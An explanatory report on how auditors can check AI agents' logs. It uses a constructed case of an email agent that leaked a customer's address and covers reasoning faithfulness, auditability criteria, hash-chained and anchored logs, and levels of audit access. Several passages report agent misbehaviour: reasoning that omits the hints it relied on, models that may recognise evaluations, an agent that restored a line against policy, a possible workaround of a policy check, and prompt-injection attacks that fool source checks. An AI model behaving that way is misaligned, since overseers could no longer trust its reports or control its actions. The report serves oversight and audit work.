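Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which can save a developer a lot of time. If the agent wrote that the policy check had flagged the account number and that removing it would be enough, the developer would have an obvious theory about why the address stayed in the email.

The theory still needs testing, because the model also generates the reasoning, which may not mention everything that influenced the action. Raza and colleagues distinguish between whether an explanation is useful and whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects the computation that produced the result. *LEDGER* cites a 2025 experiment by researchers at Anthropic, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, in which models often used a hint to reach an answer without mentioning it in their reasoning.

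Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe a 2026 experiment that presented models with incorrect statements either as the model's own earlier thought or, with the same wording, as text from a user, a tool or memory. Models explicitly corrected a statement 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it seemed to come from another source. If an agent expresses no doubt about a step in its reasoning, that is therefore weak evidence that the step was sound.

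Some causes of failure don't show in the text, as with the leftover cache. Naagarajan and Streif also found that a model's internal activity can reveal failures that its text doesn't. They measured how much the activity in each run differed from that in successful runs. This measure ranked a failed run above a successful one about 79% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Comparing the text of the runs gave 55%, and counting the steps gave 72%. A language model that read the transcripts did no better than chance. The agents in this test all used one family of models, and the researchers warn that such a monitor would raise many false alarms where failures are rare.

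Written reasoning is most useful to a developer as a source of hypotheses. The tool results and the reruns have to decide between them.

### What builders can't see in a rented model

To measure a model's internal activity, a developer needs access to the model while it runs. A developer who rents a model through an online service normally just sends and receives text, and can't see the model's weights or internal activity. The developer may not see all of the model's reasoning either. Codex, for example, provides only a summary of it, and *LEDGER*'s program can save the reasoning only when the transcript contains it.

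Commercial services may also hide the state of the server's cache. Shah and Kathrotia suggest the harness note this in the log and, after a rollback, resend the whole prompt in a way that avoids the old cache. This makes a misleading replay less likely, but the builder cannot confirm that the new request avoided the old cache.

A supplier could also update a model, or the software that runs it, without changing the name that builders use to request it. Unless the supplier announces the change, the builder's traces may look the same before and after. The model name in a trace is sometimes a label that can refer to different versions over time. An example trace in Deshpande and colleagues' paper lists the model as "claude-3-7-sonnet-latest", though the paper's text gives the dated version used.

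Builders can reduce this risk by requesting a dated version where the supplier offers one. They can also run the same test tasks every day and watch for sudden changes in the results. A sudden change is a reason to investigate, but does not show whether the supplier altered the model, a filter or the hardware. Builders who run an open-weight model on their own machines avoid most of these problems, because they control the version and can inspect the cache and the model's internal activity.

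### Why a good debugging trace can be poor audit evidence

Detailed traces take up a lot of space. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that a million runs a day, each with a thousand recorded transfers, would produce about half a terabyte of records daily, not counting the full text. For agents that work from screenshots, a thousand transfers can take up hundreds of megabytes or more. A company may therefore keep traces for only a sample of runs and delete them after a few weeks. This is often enough for a developer, since a recurring fault will eventually turn up in the sample. But an auditor investigating a particular email might find that the company never kept the trace, or deleted it before the dispute began.

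Developers also change traces for good reasons. They remove personal data, correct labels, and add results from later reruns, which can be hard to tell apart from the original results. A developer may be able to explain the fault from a trace but not determine whether the approval covered the final text.

The company under audit usually keeps the trace as well. Shah and Kathrotia's system stores its records where the agent cannot alter them and links them so that later changes can be detected. But Shah and Kathrotia explicitly leave out operators who can rewrite the whole store, and in the email case that operator could be the company whose conduct is in question.

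## What must a record contain to settle whether an agent broke a rule?

In the email case, suppose the approver clicked "approve" in a chat program that the harness does not log. The trace could show how the home address got into the email, but not whether a human had approved the message.

Nian and colleagues set out what a record must contain before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict. By their criteria, the email agent would not be auditable on this point, no matter how careful the audit was.

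### Five conditions for a verdict

A verdict in this framework identifies an action, its context, whether it complied with a stated policy, who or what was responsible, and what protects the record from alteration. Each part depends on a condition with its own measures:

| Condition | Auditor's question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable actions | What happened? | Share of relevant actions that appear in the record; share of the necessary details that survive for each |
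| Coverage of the whole run | In what context? | Share of the run's phases that appear; number of steps, or amount of time, in the missing phases |
| Checkable policy | Did the action comply? | Share of rules that the record can decide; delay between a breach and the moment the record reveals it |
| Attributable responsibility | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility; average length of the chain recovered |
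| Trustworthy evidence | Is the record genuine? | Strength of protection against tampering, on a scale from 0 to 3; time needed to verify it |

A system can meet some of these conditions and fail others. For example, if a log shows that the agent queried the database but omits the search terms and the result, an auditor can't reconstruct the query. Trustworthy evidence matters for all the other conditions, because someone could have edited an unprotected log to make the agent look compliant.

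Nian and colleagues argue that other possible conditions, such as privacy, limit how a company may gather evidence but do not help determine whether an agent broke a rule. They do not formally prove that the five conditions are enough, and they have not yet used all five to audit a deployed system from start to finish.

### The email case in numbers

In this constructed example, five actions in the email run matter to an auditor: the database query, the blocked attempt to send, the request for approval, the approval and the final send. The log contains only the query and the final send, so action coverage is 2 ÷ 5, or 0.4.

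Suppose also that reconstructing either action requires four details: the time, the agent, the customer and the content (the data returned or the text sent). The log records all of these except the content, so its fidelity is 0.75. If the run has four phases (lookup, blocked attempt, approval and sending), the log shows two, so phase coverage is 0.5. The missing phases contain three actions.

These scores don't show which questions the log can answer. That depends on the rules, and the company might have six:

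| Rule | Evidence needed | Original log | With an approval field |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sends email only in office hours | Time of the final send | Comply | Comply |
| The agent looks up a customer before writing to them | Customer and time, for both the query and the send | Comply | Comply |
| A human approves each email before it goes out | Time of the approval and the email it covers | Undecidable | Comply |
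| Only a team leader may approve | Name of the approver | Undecidable | Violate |
| The approver sees the exact text that the agent sends | Text shown and text sent | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| After a block, the agent may try only once more | Every blocked attempt | Undecidable | Undecidable |

For the last column, the harness has added one field to the entry for the final send, giving the approver's name and the time of approval. The name belongs to a trainee, so the field shows that somebody approved the email in time, but that it was the wrong person. The share of decidable rules doubles from 0.33 to 0.67. The entry for the send now also documents the approval, which raises action coverage, but only to 0.6.

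An auditor could check the rule about the exact text only if the approval screen saved what it displayed, or a digital fingerprint of it, to compare with what the mail server sent. Checking the rule about retries requires an entry for each blocked attempt. Nian and colleagues point out that without these entries, an auditor can't tell a clean run from one in which the agent worked around the policy check.

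A log with every action except the approval would have a high coverage score, 0.8, but would not show whether anyone had approved the email. Nian and colleagues count a run as auditable when its measures reach thresholds chosen for the particular deployment, but they don't explain how to choose those thresholds. A company would probably learn more by asking what evidence it needs to check each of its rules.

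### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

The framework allows three outcomes for a rule: comply, violate and undecidable. Nian and colleagues prove that a rule is undecidable if it needs a field that an auditor cannot recover from any of the relevant entries. Adding more entries of the same kind doesn't help, because they lack the same field.

A company that logged 10,000 emails without an approval field could therefore not show that any of them had been approved. The researchers call this "not a deep result", and it follows almost directly from their definition of decidable. It is useful as a warning to whoever designs the log, because the fields they choose determine which rules anyone can check later.

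The definition is slightly too strict, since a record can sometimes prove a breach even when fields are missing. Suppose a rule requires an agent to get a team leader's approval for each email and to send it during office hours. A record showing that the agent sent an email at 3 a.m. proves a breach, even if it omits the approval.

*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) proves a more general version that avoids this problem. If a run that complied and a run that did not could leave the same record, no checker that uses only that record can be right about both. For example, an email that someone approved by chat and an email that nobody approved would leave the same two log entries. The result applies to a human auditor, a rule-checking program and a language model that reads the log.

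The wording of a rule can also affect whether a log can settle if an agent broke it. Huang gives the example of a telephone company's agent that must not restore a line whose contract has ended. If the rule refers to what the company's database showed the agent, a good log is enough. If it refers to whether the contract had really ended, the auditor also has to know that the database was accurate and up to date.

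### Why a missing entry doesn't prove a breach

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) examined how often recorded runs contain the evidence needed to check such rules. They replayed three public collections of agent security test runs through a program that checks sequences of events against formal rules. A typical rule allowed an agent to delete something only after an approval. Explicit approvals appeared in none of 6,899 runs from AgentDojo, 6 of 483 from STAC and 2 of 571 from R-Judge. All three collections recorded the order of actions but not their times.

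Without approvals, the program could do little more than flag risky types of action, such as sending an email, which can be part of an attack or part of the task the user asked for. On AgentDojo, it flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 36 of 123 ordinary runs (29.3%).

The program counted every missing approval as a breach, whereas Nian and colleagues would call many of these cases undecidable. Which is right depends on how approvals are logged. A missing approval is strong evidence of a breach if the harness can't send an email without first recording one, but weak evidence if staff can approve by chat. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of phase coverage doesn't distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded, and they suggest explicitly marking the start and end of each phase. The harness could also write "no approval requested" in the log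 entry for the sent email.

AgentDojo's users give one instruction and the agent then works alone, so nobody gets the chance to approve anything, and better logging alone would not have added approvals to the record. STAC's users write several messages, and Kekatos and colleagues found clear permission in 39 of its 483 runs, but only three of those permissions came before the harmful step.

They found a very different pattern in τ-bench, a collection of airline and retail customer-service runs in which the agent must ask before changing anything. Their search found explicit permission from the user before a change in 52.5% of 1,980 runs, or about 59% of the runs in which the agent made a change. The other runs with changes may include breaches, but the search may also have missed permission in unusual wording. When users give approval in ordinary sentences, an auditor has to decide which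 sentences count as permission.

All four are research collections, so these figures don't show how often companies' own logs omit approvals. They do show that an approval field is useless if the agent's work never includes a moment when someone can approve. For this reason Kekatos and colleagues describe the right fields as "necessary but not sufficient". They propose twelve for each event:

- the time, the session and who acted
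- the tool, the action, the object it affected and the recipient
- the source of the information and how far to trust that source
- an identifier for the approval
- the state of the system before and after

Each field added to a record makes it possible to check more rules. On AgentDojo's banking runs, a rule that considered only the type of action flagged 79.2% of successful attacks and 44.0% of ordinary runs. When the record included the recipient's identity, a rule could consider whether the account had dealt with that person before, and it flagged 70.0% of successful attacks and 24.0% of ordinary runs. Rules about approvals or time could not be tested. For example, if consent lasts for 24 hours, a log that shows only the order of events looks the same whether an agent exports data 12 hours after consent, which complies, or 48 hours after, which does not.

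A run that no checker flags may still break a rule. Huang applied several methods to 456 recorded runs of a telephone company's agent. The benchmark's own outcome check flagged 231. Checking the runs against the company's rules as well raised the total to 391, and two further methods raised it to 407. In one run that the benchmark had counted as a success, the agent read that a line's contract had ended and restored the line anyway. Huang warns against treating the other 49 runs as evidence of compliance, because they may break rules that none of the methods could check.

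### When the question is a legal one

Legal questions often depend on categories that software doesn't record. A log may show that an agent sent a file to an outside address without showing that the file contained personal data. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that a record can answer such a question only if it labels events by legal category and includes the relation the answer depends on, such as one text being derived from another or a permission being valid when the agent used it.

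The criterion covers yes-or-no questions about particular events. Janssen works through four:

| Question | What a plain action log shows | What the record must add |
|---|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the controlled environment? | A message went out | The kind of data, and whether the destination was outside |
| Could a human have intervened? | The action went ahead | Who had authority to stop it, and how long they had |
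| Did an information barrier hold? | One agent read a file and another sent a message | Whether the message drew on the file, and which side of the barrier each was on |
| Was delegated authority valid when the agent used it? | The agent used it | When someone granted or withdrew it, and what it covered |

The third question is the hardest to answer from a log. For example, a company may allow one agent to access a "deal room" containing confidential information that could affect share prices, and allow another to message its trading desk. But if a message uses information from the deal room, the two actions together may breach the barrier that keeps such information from traders. A plain log would have the same two entries whether or not the message used that information.

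*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes a similar case at a bank. Because the breach doesn't show up in either agent's own history, the paper proposes a shared ledger of which agents have accessed restricted data. Once an agent had accessed data on one side of the barrier, the system would treat any action involving the other side as a violation. This is much easier to check than whether information actually flowed, but it would also flag harmless messages. The paper reports no experiments, so how often that would happen is unknown.

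It may be impossible to prove that information flowed, even with a very good record. The harness can record that deal-room text was in the model's prompt, but not that the text influenced the message. Janssen excludes from the criterion what happens inside the model, summaries that lose their sources, and people who copy information from one screen to another. Links that a language model adds afterwards, as in *LEDGER*, are weaker evidence than links the harness recorded as it passed the text along.

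Janssen supports the criterion by showing, for each question, what a plain log lacks. A proposed experiment would test it further by having three panels of experts judge the same cases, one using only an action log, another using a log with links between events, and the third using a log with both links and legal labels. If the panel with the plain log answered questions about relations as well as the panel with the fullest record, the criterion would be false or trivial. Recruitment was still pending when the July 2026 report described the plan, and no results appear to have been published since.

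Janssen's earlier working paper, *A Supervisory-Evidence Ontology for Agentic AI under EU Law* (2026), lists five questions a supervisor would ask about an agent's action: who took it, on what authority, using what data, under which version of the policy and with what human involvement. It compares 14 existing schemes for describing agents, data and their use. Of five important data-protection concepts, which include consent and the lawful basis for using someone's data, four were missing from every scheme designed for agents. Janssen classified the schemes alone and discloses a professional interest in the adoption of such specifications, through a consultancy that provides AI governance services.

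### Tracing responsibility through delegation

An auditor who has established a breach still has to find out who was responsible. Nian and colleagues represent responsibility as a chain from whatever carried out the action back to the person who started the task. Suppose the employee had asked a planning agent for help, and the planning agent had passed the task to the email agent. The chain for the final send would then run from the email agent to the planning agent to the employee.

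If the log named only the email agent, the recovered chain would have a length of one. Adding the planning agent would raise the length to two, but the action would still not count as fully attributed. A log that named the email agent and the employee but not the planning agent would also give a length of one, because the measure stops at the first gap. When several agents contribute to one result, the auditor has to recover a network instead of a chain.

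*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping two maps. One traces authority from the human user through the operator, the main agent and any subagents to the tool. The other traces information from its sources to wherever it ends up. In the email case, the first would show who allowed the agent to write to the customer, and the second would show that the home address came from the database. An auditor needs both because the agent may have been allowed to email the customer but not to include the address.

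When an agent retries a task or resumes after a crash, it may use one approval several times, so a single click could appear to cover two different drafts. The record format proposed by Shah and Kathrotia therefore includes an identifier for each approval, the number of times the agent has used it and the person or organisation responsible. In their test with planted faults, they could trace 98.3% of the faults to the right step with the full record. Removing the details of authorisation and of the server's cache cut that share to 65.0%, and removing the links between pieces of text cut it to 48.3%.

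An approval entry also doesn't show that the approver understood the message. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a reviewer facing a long block of text under time pressure may approve it without reading it carefully. *A Supervisory-Evidence Ontology for Agentic AI under EU Law* uses a default of 60 seconds in judging whether human review was meaningful, but that figure doesn't come from any statute. The approval in the email trace took almost five minutes, but the approver may have spent most of that time on something else.

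Even a complete chain does not settle who is legally responsible. Shah and Kathrotia stress that finding the technical source of a failure is different from allocating legal or organisational responsibility. The log might show that a trainee approved the email, but a court could still hold the company responsible for letting trainees approve emails, or the vendor responsible for an approval screen that showed only a summary.

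### What better records cost and leave out

Recording the details needed to check approvals takes little time or storage. Kekatos and colleagues note that the harness has all twelve of their fields available when it calls a tool. In Shah and Kathrotia's tests, writing a record typically took less than a ten-thousandth of a second, and the average record was 524 bytes long. A tool that Nian and colleagues helped build also checks each tool call before it runs. It typically added 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model usually takes at least a second to respond. But the tool doesn't record the full chain of delegation, and getting different companies' agents to pass along a shared identifier may be harder than storing it.

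A more serious objection is that the record could expose private data. To settle a dispute about the home address, it might have to contain the address, the customer's name and the text of the email. Labels for sensitive data would also help an intruder find it. Nian and colleagues suggest recording selectively, redacting, and storing fingerprints in place of text, but they do not show which of these methods would preserve enough evidence for an audit.

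A record with every necessary field can still be wrong. Janssen writes that the criterion makes records legible but doesn't ensure that they are true. If the vendor had labelled home addresses as ordinary business data, the record would give a clear but false answer to whether personal data had left the company.

The methods also work best on rules about the structure of a run, such as which action came before another. Nian and colleagues limit their framework to such rules and leave open how to check a rule like "do not disclose information that could identify the customer". Kekatos and colleagues' general rules flagged only 23.6% of unsafe runs on R-Judge, where most of the harm lay in the meaning of the text. The recipient's complaint in the email case also depends partly on the meaning of the text. A log can prove that the approval came too late, but deciding whether a sentence reveals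 private information takes judgement.

No single run can show whether an agent treats groups of customers differently, so Janssen leaves fairness and robustness out of the criterion. An auditor could compare many runs, but Huang points out that a statistical claim has to specify the range of situations it covers, and a collection of saved runs doesn't do that by itself. If the company had kept traces only of emails that drew complaints, even perfect traces would not show how often the agent disclosed private data.

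## How can an outsider tell that an agent's log is genuine and complete?

Suppose the email agent's log now has every field an auditor needs, and it shows that a trainee approved the message. Before handing over the log, the company could change "trainee" to "team leader" to make the approval appear to follow the rules. An auditor who receives only the file cannot detect the change.

Four things can be wrong with a log, and they need different checks:

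| Question | Example in the email case | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Did someone change an entry later? | "Trainee" becomes "team leader" | Digital fingerprints of the entries, with at least one kept out of the company's reach |
| Did someone remove an entry? | The blocked first draft disappears | The same fingerprints, and a record of how long the log should be |
| Did an event go unrecorded? | The agent sends a message by a route that the harness does not log | Records that someone else holds, such as the mail provider's |
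| Was an entry false from the start? | The harness records an approval that nobody gave | Independent evidence about the event |

### A chain of three entries

A hash function turns text of any length into a short string, often called a digital fingerprint. The same text always produces the same fingerprint, and even a small change to the text produces a completely different one. SHA-256, the function most of these systems use, always produces 64 characters.

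In a hash chain, each fingerprint depends on the current entry and on the fingerprint before it:

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here eᵢ is entry number i, hᵢ is its fingerprint, H is the hash function and h₀ is a fixed starting value. A chain for the email case might look like this, with invented fingerprints shortened to four characters:

| Entry | Text | Calculation | Stored fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
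| 1 | Policy check blocks the first draft | H(e₁, h₀) | 7c1e |
| 2 | Trainee approves the second draft | H(e₂, 7c1e) | b04a |
| 3 | Mail server accepts the message | H(e₃, b04a) | 52d9 |

An auditor verifies the log by repeating the calculations and comparing the results with the stored fingerprints. If the company changes "trainee" to "team leader" in entry 2, the calculation might give e6f3 instead of the stored b04a, and the check fails at that entry. If the company also replaces b04a with e6f3, the check fails at entry 3, because that entry's fingerprint, 52d9, was calculated from b04a.

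Dropping the last entry is easier because entries 1 and 2 still match their fingerprints. The auditor sees a valid chain in which someone approved an email but the agent never sent it.

The company can also edit entry 2 and rebuild the chain by recalculating the fingerprints of entries 2 and 3. Every link is then correct, and nothing in the file shows that an earlier version existed. Hash functions are public and fast, so rebuilding even a log with a million entries would probably take only seconds.

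All three attempts fail if the auditor already holds 52d9. The edited chain and the rebuilt chain no longer lead to that value, and the shortened chain ends in b04a. A hash chain is useful mainly because one short value, kept somewhere safe, is enough to detect tampering with any entry before it.

### Signatures and the four integrity levels

The holder of a private key can add a digital signature to a log entry, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. An intruder who reaches the log but not the private key cannot rebuild a signed chain. The company usually holds the key, though, so it can alter the log and sign the new version. This is risky, because anyone who kept a signed copy of the old version could show that the company had signed two conflicting accounts.

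Signatures don't reveal a missing last entry either. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports a short test of a signed chain. The check caught altered entries and forged signatures, but it missed deletions from the end because nothing recorded how long the chain should be.

Nian and colleagues grade the protection of a record on four levels. The last column below considers what a company could still do to a log that it controls:

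| Level | Protection | What the company could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | No means of detecting a change | Edit or delete anything |
| 1: append-only | The storage does not allow anyone to delete or reorder entries | Get around the restriction, if it administers the storage |
| 2: hash-chained | Changing one entry breaks the links after it | Rebuild the chain, or drop its last entries |
| 3: signed | Third parties can check signatures without relying on the original system | Rebuild and sign again with its own key, or drop the last entries |

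A higher level can be worse in some respects. Someone can delete the last entry of a hash chain kept in an ordinary file, while a properly run append-only store would prevent this. The scale also has no level for a fingerprint held by someone outside the company, though having one may matter more than moving from level 2 to level 3.

Protection has to begin when the system writes the log entry. Nian and colleagues point out that signing a log later cannot show that nobody changed it before then. If the company signed its log only after the recipient complained, the signature would protect the log only from that point on, and the auditor would still have to check whether anyone had changed it the night before.

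### What outside parties add

Anchoring means storing a log's fingerprint outside the log owner's control. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' tool calls, keeps its audit chain on a different machine from the agent and supplies the latest fingerprint for storage in an external append-only medium. According to its documentation, if an insider with full privileges rewrites the whole audit table, only such an anchor will reveal it.

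There are several kinds of anchor:

- **An outside timestamp.** An independent service signs the fingerprint together with the time. This proves that the log existed in that form by then, though not that the events happened when the log says.
- **A published fingerprint.** If everyone can see the same value, the company can't show one version of the log to its auditor and another to a court.
- **An independent log keeper.** Another organisation stores the entries themselves. A fingerprint can show only that something changed, whereas a full copy also shows what the original said. The keeper has to be trusted with the contents, which may include personal data.

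Anchoring a log protects only the entries it already contains. If the company anchors its log every hour, it can rewrite up to an hour of entries before the next anchor. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) studied a system that periodically signs checkpoints of its log and found that up to several hundred recent events were not yet covered by a checkpoint. An auditor should therefore ask whether the company anchors its log and how often.

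Large logs often use a Merkle tree instead of a simple chain. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the resulting fingerprints in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single fingerprint, the root, remains. To prove that one entry belongs to the log, the keeper supplies only the neighbouring fingerprints on the path to the root. A log of 10,000 entries requires 14 fingerprints of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes. A second kind of proof shows that today's log begins with everything in yesterday's. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, has used this method for years.

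### A log of the model's life and a log of the agent's actions

In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian propose a design with three layers. The capture layer collects events from training software, deployment tools and the people who approve decisions. The store layer links the events in a SHA-256 hash chain. Organisations can add signatures, outside timestamps or a shared ledger run by a neutral party. The use layer lets auditors verify the chain, reconstruct a timeline and export part of it.

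The log has separate entries for human decisions, including approvals, waivers of normal controls and formal statements about data licensing. Each entry names the person responsible and gives the reasons and any conditions. A company that does not want to share its full log can give a partner a signed reference to an entry and a few harmless details. The researchers built a small open-source version that records approvals through a short series of prompts, so a compliance officer can add one without changing the application's code.

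The design follows a model from training to deployment and monitoring. In the email case, it could show which model version and instructions were in use and who had approved the launch. It can also log requests, responses and triggered guardrails, but Nian and colleagues note that its list of events leaves out the actions that define an agent's run, such as tool calls, retries and delegation. Replaying a plain chain cannot confirm that nobody has cut it short, as the three-entry example shows, so the paper's claim that replay confirms this depends on one of the optional anchors.

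*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) presents PunkGo, a design for agents that run on people's own computers, where no company keeps a central log. Agents submit their actions to a small trusted program, the kernel, which checks what each agent may change, can pause risky actions for human approval, and records the result in a Merkle tree. The kernel handled about 400 actions a second, with a typical delay of under 1.3 milliseconds.

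PunkGo protects the log against the agent, but not against the computer's owner or anyone else with full control of the machine, who can stop the kernel, alter the stored data and build a new tree. Zhang leaves this threat to future versions, which would use secure hardware and outside copies of the root. Some details also come from whoever submits the action. When an agent runs a program, for example, it supplies a fingerprint that is copied into the log and the figure that the kernel uses for the size of the output.

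### Recording a call before it runs

If the harness logs each action only after it happens, a crash in between can leave the action unrecorded. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a system that suspends each tool call before it runs, scans its contents for 22 patterns associated with attacks, and checks it against the company's policies. The system then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a human. The decision goes into a hash chain, signed with the agent's key.

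The 8.3-millisecond delay mentioned earlier was the median for Aegis over 1,000 consecutive calls on a local installation. For 95% of calls, the delay was no more than 14.7 milliseconds. Aegis raised false alarms on 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. All six were database queries with an "or" condition, which resembles a common attack. At that rate, a company whose agents made 10,000 similar calls a day would get about 120 false alarms a day. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks that the researchers had collected, but those were of known types.

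These measurements provide little evidence about the log itself. Yuan and colleagues tested blocking, delay and false alarms, but did not report trying to tamper with the record. Their delay figure covers scanning, policy checks and communication, and they do not mention the time needed to store the signed entry safely. Aegis also records only calls that pass through its own client library, so if a program contacted the mail server directly, the call would not appear in the log.

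Storing each decision safely takes time. The system that Shaw studied decides whether each tool call may run, and it answers only after the decision is on disk. If it cannot store the decision, it gives no answer. At low load, a decision took 28.6 milliseconds on average, including 12.9 to store it. One customer's log could handle about 58 decisions a second before delays became long, although all the tests ran on a single laptop.

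Shaw tested whether the log stayed complete by crashing, freezing or slowing the database and other components in 70 runs, with 155,946 requests in total. Every decision that a client received had exactly one log entry. For comparison, Shaw then let the database confirm each entry before writing it to disk. Crashes in five such runs destroyed the entries for seven decisions that clients had already received. Every chain still passed verification, because the lost entries were the newest ones.

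Only the clients' own records revealed the loss. During the tests, each client gave every request a unique identifier and recorded the answer it received, so that a separate program could later compare the clients' records with the system's.

The opposite error was much more common. The log contained 287 decisions that never reached the client and 4,548 that arrived after the client's software would have stopped waiting. In the email case, an entry might show that the system allowed the agent to send the message, even though the agent had already given up. Shaw warns auditors to treat such a log as a list of decisions and to look elsewhere for proof that an action took place.

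The company can set the system to refuse a call when no answer comes, or to let it run and leave a marker that it ran without a decision. The second option was the default in the version tested. An auditor who relies on the rule "no action without a record" should check this setting first.

### Why the agent should not write its own record

If someone asks the email agent whether a human approved the message, the model answers from the text in its context. That text may no longer include the relevant history, or it may include a false statement about the approval from a web page. A model may misreport what it read or why it acted, so Shah and Kathrotia want the harness to write each record at the moment information moves.

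It is easy to fake the stated source of a piece of text. Shah and Kathrotia cite the replay study by Kekatos and colleagues, in which a single planted line defeated a simple source check in most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The solution was to link each tool result to the call that produced it and ignore any statement of origin in the result's text.

Keeping the log outside the model's control protects it from a mistaken or manipulated agent, but not from a dishonest company, which normally runs the harness too. For an auditor, a log from a separate service is better evidence than one from the harness, and a record from a business with no stake in the dispute is better still. Even a well-protected log can have gaps. Shah and Kathrotia say they have not solved the problem of actions taken through unlogged channels, or of attackers flooding the log with events.

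### Matching the log with other people's records

Shaw gives the example of an agent that issues a $450 refund just before the database crashes and loses its last few seconds of data. The chain still verifies, but it contains no record of the refund. The bank would have a record of the payment.

To test whether an agent's log is complete, an auditor can compare it item by item with records kept by mail providers and cloud companies, preferably using an identifier that appears in both. A mail provider can list the messages an account sent, and a cloud company may be able to list the files an account opened. The auditor should get these lists directly from the provider, since the company being audited could leave items out of a copy.

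Suppose the mail provider lists 1,000 messages from the agent's account in one month, and the agent's log has 998 entries for sent emails. The totals differ by only two, but when the auditor matches messages to entries one by one, five messages have no entry and three entries have no message. The five could mean that the log has gaps or that another program uses the same account. The three could be failed deliveries, decisions the agent never carried out, or false entries.

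This method finds only events that left a trace with someone else. The mail provider never received the blocked first draft, so its list can't show how many times the agent tried. A query to the company's own database may leave no outside trace, and emails the agent sent from a personal account would not appear on the list. For actions on a computer that the company controls, Shaw mentions a tool called guardscope, which compares what the operating system observed with what the control had checked. Shaw also quotes a draft internet standard, according to which "no check of records can answer" whether every relevant action produced a record.

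### Working without a log

Sometimes only the agents' output survives, for example when someone has pasted it into a report without the log. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao et al., 2026) tests whether an auditor can still tell which agent wrote which part. In the paper's method, each agent has a secret key that slightly changes its odds of choosing particular words. The changes are too small for a reader to notice, but an auditor who holds all the keys can look for each agent's pattern and find where one agent stopped and another began.

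In conversations among four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. The best method that used only the text's content and style reached 73% to 77%, and ordinary language models scored below 33%.

A second experiment used the Who&When benchmark to test a harder task, naming the agent that had caused a failure. Three standard methods were right in about 35% to 54% of cases when the transcript included the agents' names, but in only 0% to 4.2% after the researchers removed them. Recovering the names from the hidden patterns before applying the methods raised accuracy to between 21.5% and 24.5%, so an investigator would still name the wrong agent about three times out of four.

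The method works only if the builders installed it before the agents wrote anything. Heavy rewriting weakens the patterns, and the researchers did not test the method against attempts to remove or forge them. In the email case, it might show that the email agent wrote the sentence containing the home address and that a planning agent wrote the greeting. It could not show whether a human approved the message, because a click on "approve" leaves no pattern in the text.

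*Auditable Agents* relies on this method and Aegis as evidence, and it shares authors with both. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and call for independent replication.

### Entries that were false from the start

If the trainee had approved the email while using the team leader's account, a correctly working harness would have recorded the team leader's name. The company could sign that entry, chain it, anchor it within a second and give a copy to an independent keeper, and the entry would pass every later check despite naming the wrong person.

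The fingerprints would prove that nobody had changed the entry since the harness wrote it, but not that the entry was true or that the log covered everything the agent did. To find out who really approved the message, the auditor would have to look outside the log, perhaps by checking which computer the approval came from or whether the team leader was at work that day.

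## What can an auditor verify at each level of access?

An auditor who suspects that the trainee used the team leader's account has to look beyond the log, and the company largely decides how far. It might offer only a test account, or it might open its code, traces and login records and let the auditor question staff.

### Access to the system

With black-box access, an auditor gives the agent inputs and sees its outputs, much as a customer would. Gray-box access adds some internal information, such as traces, standing instructions or the model's written reasoning. White-box access covers all the internals, including the harness's source code and the model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training.

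An agent can fall under two of these labels at once. The vendor of the email agent can show an auditor all of its harness code but not the model's weights, because it rents the model. A report of white-box access should therefore specify which part of the agent the access covers.

An auditor with only a test account can invent 200 customers with home addresses and ask the agent to write to each one. If even one email contains an address, the auditor has proved that the agent can disclose addresses, without relying on the company's word. If none does, the auditor knows only how the agent handled those 200 requests. Real customer records may be messier, and the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its safety argument that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

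Black-box tests also can't show whether anyone approved last month's emails. With gray-box access, the auditor can read the traces and compare the text on the approval screen with the text the mail server sent, if the harness saved both.

METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had this kind of access when it assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before deployment. It could use the model for ten business days with the model's reasoning visible. It also received the model's scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, and interviewed a staff member (METR, 2026). METR ran a few tests itself, but most of its evidence came from Anthropic, which shows how internal information can make an auditor better informed but also more dependent on the company.

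With white-box access to ordinary code, an auditor can settle some questions for every run. If the policy check contains a rule for account numbers and none for home addresses, the auditor knows without sampling any emails that it will let addresses through. Model weights don't allow this, because nobody can tell what a model will write next by reading them. With the weights, an auditor can still repeat a run on the same model and measure its internal activity. A measure like Naagarajan and Streif's could help an auditor choose runs to inspect, but it is too weak to decide a case.

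### Access to people and documents

Some facts about an agent are in neither its code nor its traces. The trainee might tell the auditor that everyone on the team knows the team leader's password. An old email might show that a manager chose to give approvers a summary because reading whole messages took too long. The auditor still has to check this evidence, for instance by comparing the team leader's login times with the staff rota.

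METR's earlier work for Anthropic relied heavily on this kind of access. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, and its staff answered questions in writing and in interviews. For a review the following March, METR (2026) saw five passages that the public version left out and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

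| Access | What it can establish about the email agent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The agent can disclose an address, if a test produces one | Why it happened, how often it happens to real customers, and whether anyone approved |
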